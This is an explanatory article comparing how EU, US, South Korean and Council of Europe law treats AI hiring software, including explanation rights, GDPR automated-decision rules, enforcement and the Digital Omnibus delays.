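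Human review of automated scores could be as limited in Berlin as in an understaffed American agency. The EU's AI Act requires that the recruiter be able to overrule an applicant's low score, but it does not specify how many of the 480 unread applications anyone has to check.

Only some employers must assess hiring software's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The European Commission's *Article 27* limits this duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A public hospital would have to assess its hiring software, but a shoe shop would not. A bank would have to assess its lending software but usually not its hiring software. The Commission's *Recital 96* links the duty to services that matter to individuals, such as healthcare and housing, but a job applicant has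 much the same interest in fair treatment at a shoe shop. Data protection law narrows the gap because it often requires private employers to assess systems that evaluate people automatically.

### What the rejected applicant in Berlin can do

Article 86 gives an applicant the right to an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the applicant considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. The employer has to give "clear and meaningful explanations", but the article sets no deadline.

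The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, already gives applicants related rights. Article 22 generally prohibits companies from making decisions with significant effects *solely* by automated means. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the applicant can still ask for a person to step in and can contest the result.

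In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender relies heavily on the score. The ruling weakened an argument that employers might make, that Article 22 does not apply to them because a recruiter makes the final choice. The same reasoning could cover a ranking that determines which 20 applications a recruiter reads.

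In 2025, the court also ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough.

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. The new right should still help when a recruiter actually reviews the ranking, since the GDPR's Article 22 does not cover those decisions. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people need explanations to challenge unfair, discriminatory or mistaken decisions.

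European applicants have also had this problem without AI. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that Galina Meister, a rejected engineer, had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, though its refusal to tell her could count as evidence of discrimination.

Anyone who suspects a breach of the AI Act can complain to a national regulator, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*. If a developer builds software on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises it instead. Bodies that enforce discrimination law can also obtain an AI system's documents through the regulator. That could help with a problem applicants face in the United States, where they must describe a plausible claim before seeing any evidence.

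Fines for breaking the main developer and employer duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms the limit is the lower of the two, and the Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger companies. A developer with 500 employees and a turnover of €100 million therefore now faces a maximum fine of €3 million instead of €15 million. The fines go to public budgets, so an applicant who wants compensation has to sue under the GDPR or national discrimination law.

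### The same software in Chicago

No federal law requires the American company to test, document or register its software before selling it to a private employer in Chicago, and no general federal law requires the employer to tell applicants about the software. Federal discrimination law applies once the employer uses the software, and the applicant has to start the case.

An applicant who suspects racial discrimination must first file a complaint with the EEOC, generally within 180 or 300 days. The applicant must then show that the employer intended to discriminate or that the software had a disparate impact. An applicant who proves disparate impact can get a job or back pay, but Title VII allows punitive damages and damages for distress only for intentional discrimination, and it caps them at $300,000 per person even against the largest employers.

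If the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers the ranking, the applicant can also dispute errors, and the employer must provide a copy of the report before rejecting the applicant because of it.

States and cities fill some of the gaps. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring, and has expressly prohibited uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect. California requires employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. New York City requires employers to have such a tool independently audited for bias within the year before they use it, and to publish a summary of the audit. But employers may still use a tool that does badly in its audit, and researchers who checked 391 employers in the city found only 18 published audits. Employers can avoid the requirement by deciding for themselves that the software does not substantially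 replace human judgement.

| Law | Who must show what, and to whom | Before or after harm | What the rejected applicant can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (hiring duties from December 2027) | Developer: that the software meets the requirements, to regulators; employer: that it uses the software, to applicants | Before | Ask for an explanation; complain to a regulator |
| GDPR | Employer: that it may lawfully use the data and any fully automated decision, to regulators and courts | Both | Contest an automated decision; complain; sue for compensation |
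| US federal discrimination law | Applicant: intent or a disparity, to a court; employer: that a criterion causing a disparity is job-related | After | Complain to the EEOC, then sue |
| Illinois law | Employer: that it uses AI, to applicants | Before, with claims after | Complain to the state, then sue |
| New York City law | Employer: results of a bias audit, to the public | Before | Read the audit; complain to the city |
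| Colorado law (from January 2027) | Employer: notice and reasons, to applicants | Both | Correct data; ask for human review |

A European developer has to collect evidence whether or not anyone complains, while in the United States that evidence might never be produced. But American courts allow class actions and give broad access to an opponent's documents once a case is under way, and private suits have played a larger part in enforcement there than in Europe.

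### Weighing benefits and protecting each person

The right to an explanation shows how the two approaches differ in principle. Suppose, with invented figures, that an employer rejects 10,000 applicants a year and 2% of them ask why. At €50 each, the 200 explanations cost €10,000. If five reveal a mistake, each mistake found costs €2,000. An agency using benefit-cost analysis would require explanations only if finding a mistake, and making employers more careful, were worth more than that. Article 86 gives each applicant the right to an explanation without such a test, and the applicant does not have to show that the software makes more mistakes than a recruiter would.

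EU legislators did weigh costs when they wrote the act, however. They placed lighter duties on less dangerous systems and asked developers to reduce risk only as far as technically feasible. When the Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list, it must take into account that use's benefits to individuals and society.

Removing a use from the list is harder. The Commission can do so only if the use no longer poses any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and if the removal would not lower the overall level of protection. Large benefits can therefore be a reason not to list a use, but they are not enough to justify removing one already listed. An American agency could in principle repeal a protection simply because its costs exceed its benefits, unless a statute requires the protection.

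American law also includes rights that do not depend on benefit-cost analysis. Trump's 2019 order told agencies to protect civil liberties while reducing barriers, and an employer that deliberately rejects Black applicants cannot defend itself by showing that this saved money. That prohibition is as firm as any in the AI Act, but the United States mostly does not require private companies to show beforehand that they will comply with it.

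The EU also uses regulatory sandboxes. Each member country must have at least one running by August 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), and the AI Office can set up another for systems it supervises. A company that follows its agreed plan in good faith avoids fines under the act but remains liable for harm to others. Senator Cruz's bill would instead exempt a company from a rule for up to ten years.

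### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025. Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents national governments, approved it on 29 June. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* describes the 24 July publication as last-minute. The changes took effect three days later, less than a week before the duties on hiring software were due to start.

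| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the list, including hiring | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Systems that claim an exception from the high-risk list | Registration | Simpler registration |
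| Industrial machinery | AI Act and machinery law | Mainly machinery law, with equivalent AI requirements by August 2028 |
| AI that makes fake intimate images or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for the delay. Many countries had been slow to set up regulators, and the technical standards developers would use to comply were not ready. Developers that follow an approved standard are presumed to comply with the law. Without a standard, each company has to work out for itself what "sufficiently representative" data means, and may guess wrong.

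The second reason is well supported. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament. Politics also played a part. *EU AI Act implementation*, from the European research project ALFIE, links the changes to a growing debate about how to balance innovation, competitiveness and public protection.

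In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had called for a two-year pause. That November, after drafts of a wider package that also included changes to the GDPR were leaked, 127 civil society organisations and trade unions warned of the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. The separate GDPR part, which contained the Commission's proposal to loosen Article 22, does not appear to have become law.

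Raposo (2026) makes the opposite criticism in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the act regulates high-risk systems too heavily and that the Omnibus gave the EU more time but made changes that are "more cosmetic than real."

The text partly supports both sides. Legislators kept nearly all of the developer's duties, so a company that found them excessive in 2025 will probably still find them excessive in 2027. Job applicants, however, lose 16 months of protection. The right to an explanation in Article 86 still takes effect in August 2026, but hiring software does not legally count as high-risk until December 2027, so applicants probably cannot use the right before then.

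Some people will wait longer, because a tool that is lawfully on the EU market before December 2027 is exempt until the developer significantly changes its design. The developer can keep selling the same version, so if the Berlin employer bought such a tool in 2028, its applicants would apparently have no right to an explanation under the act. Developers often update AI products, so many exemptions may be short, but the rule gives developers a reason to delay improvements that would end the exemption. Tools for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

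### South Korea and the Council of Europe

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It supports the AI industry and places duties on companies that supply "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used in hiring. These companies must manage risks, provide for human oversight, keep records and tell users that a product relies on AI.

In hiring, the "user" under South Korea's AI act will often be the employer who bought the software, and the law does not clearly require anyone to tell the applicant. Korean civil society groups criticised this focus on users. Under the act, people whom AI seriously affects should still be able to get an explanation, as far as is technically and reasonably possible. A separate privacy law lets people refuse some fully automated decisions or ask for the reasons. The AI act adopts much of Europe's structure but has far weaker penalties. Fines stop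 at 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that ratify it must make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and that people can challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights. For private companies, each country can choose between applying the convention's duties and taking "other appropriate measures". American negotiators had reportedly pressed for that flexibility.

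The United States signed the convention under Biden but does not appear to have ratified it, and signing alone creates no duties for an American employer. Even ratification might change little for the applicant in Chicago, since the government could argue that existing discrimination law is an appropriate measure.

### Are the systems converging?

The EU and the United States have both eased the burden on AI companies since 2025. EU legislators amended a statute, published new dates and left most duties in place, while American agencies mostly took steps that are easier to reverse, such as withdrawing guidance.

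Some American states are closer to Europe's approach than the federal government is. Colorado's law requires notice, reasons and human review, and it takes effect eleven months before the EU's duties on AI in hiring. A rejected applicant in Denver may therefore have a specific right to an explanation of an AI-assisted decision sooner than one in Berlin, at least where Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. Both Colorado and the EU postponed their rules before anyone had to follow them.

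The two governments' concerns about frontier models have become more similar. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The six companies in Trump's accord promised somewhat similar controls, but only voluntarily.

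The EU and the US federal government have diverged on AI systems that produce fake intimate images. The EU's new ban covers systems that foreseeably produce such images if their developers have not taken reasonable precautions. The US Justice Department supported xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on similar technology.

### American pressure on foreign rules

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and criticised foreign governments for "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. Ten days later Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations burden American companies. He repeated the threat in August 2025 and added possible limits on chip exports.

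Most of these threats concerned taxes, online content and competition, and few were specifically about the AI Act. They may have made European legislators more willing to delay the act, but people outside the negotiations cannot easily tell how much. The missing standards and the demands of European companies were enough to justify a delay, and legislators who only wanted to satisfy Washington would have had little reason to add a new ban.

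### Do European duties bind American companies?

Repealing American rules does not exempt American companies from the EU's AI Act, which applies to any developer that sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the company is based. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes the act as applying globally on that basis. The act also covers developers and employers outside the EU if the system's output is used there. It would therefore normally cover a Boston employer that uses AI to rank applicants for a job in its Dublin office, but not one filling a job in Ohio with local applicants.

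European duties may also affect products sold in the United States, because a company often finds it cheaper to build one version for both markets. Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". It is most likely to occur with the developer's duties. If the American company tests its model for bias and adds logs in order to sell it in Berlin, the employer in Chicago will probably get the same tested model, including the logs. The employer's duties are easier to confine to Europe, because each explanation goes to one applicant and a company can choose to send them only to applicants there.
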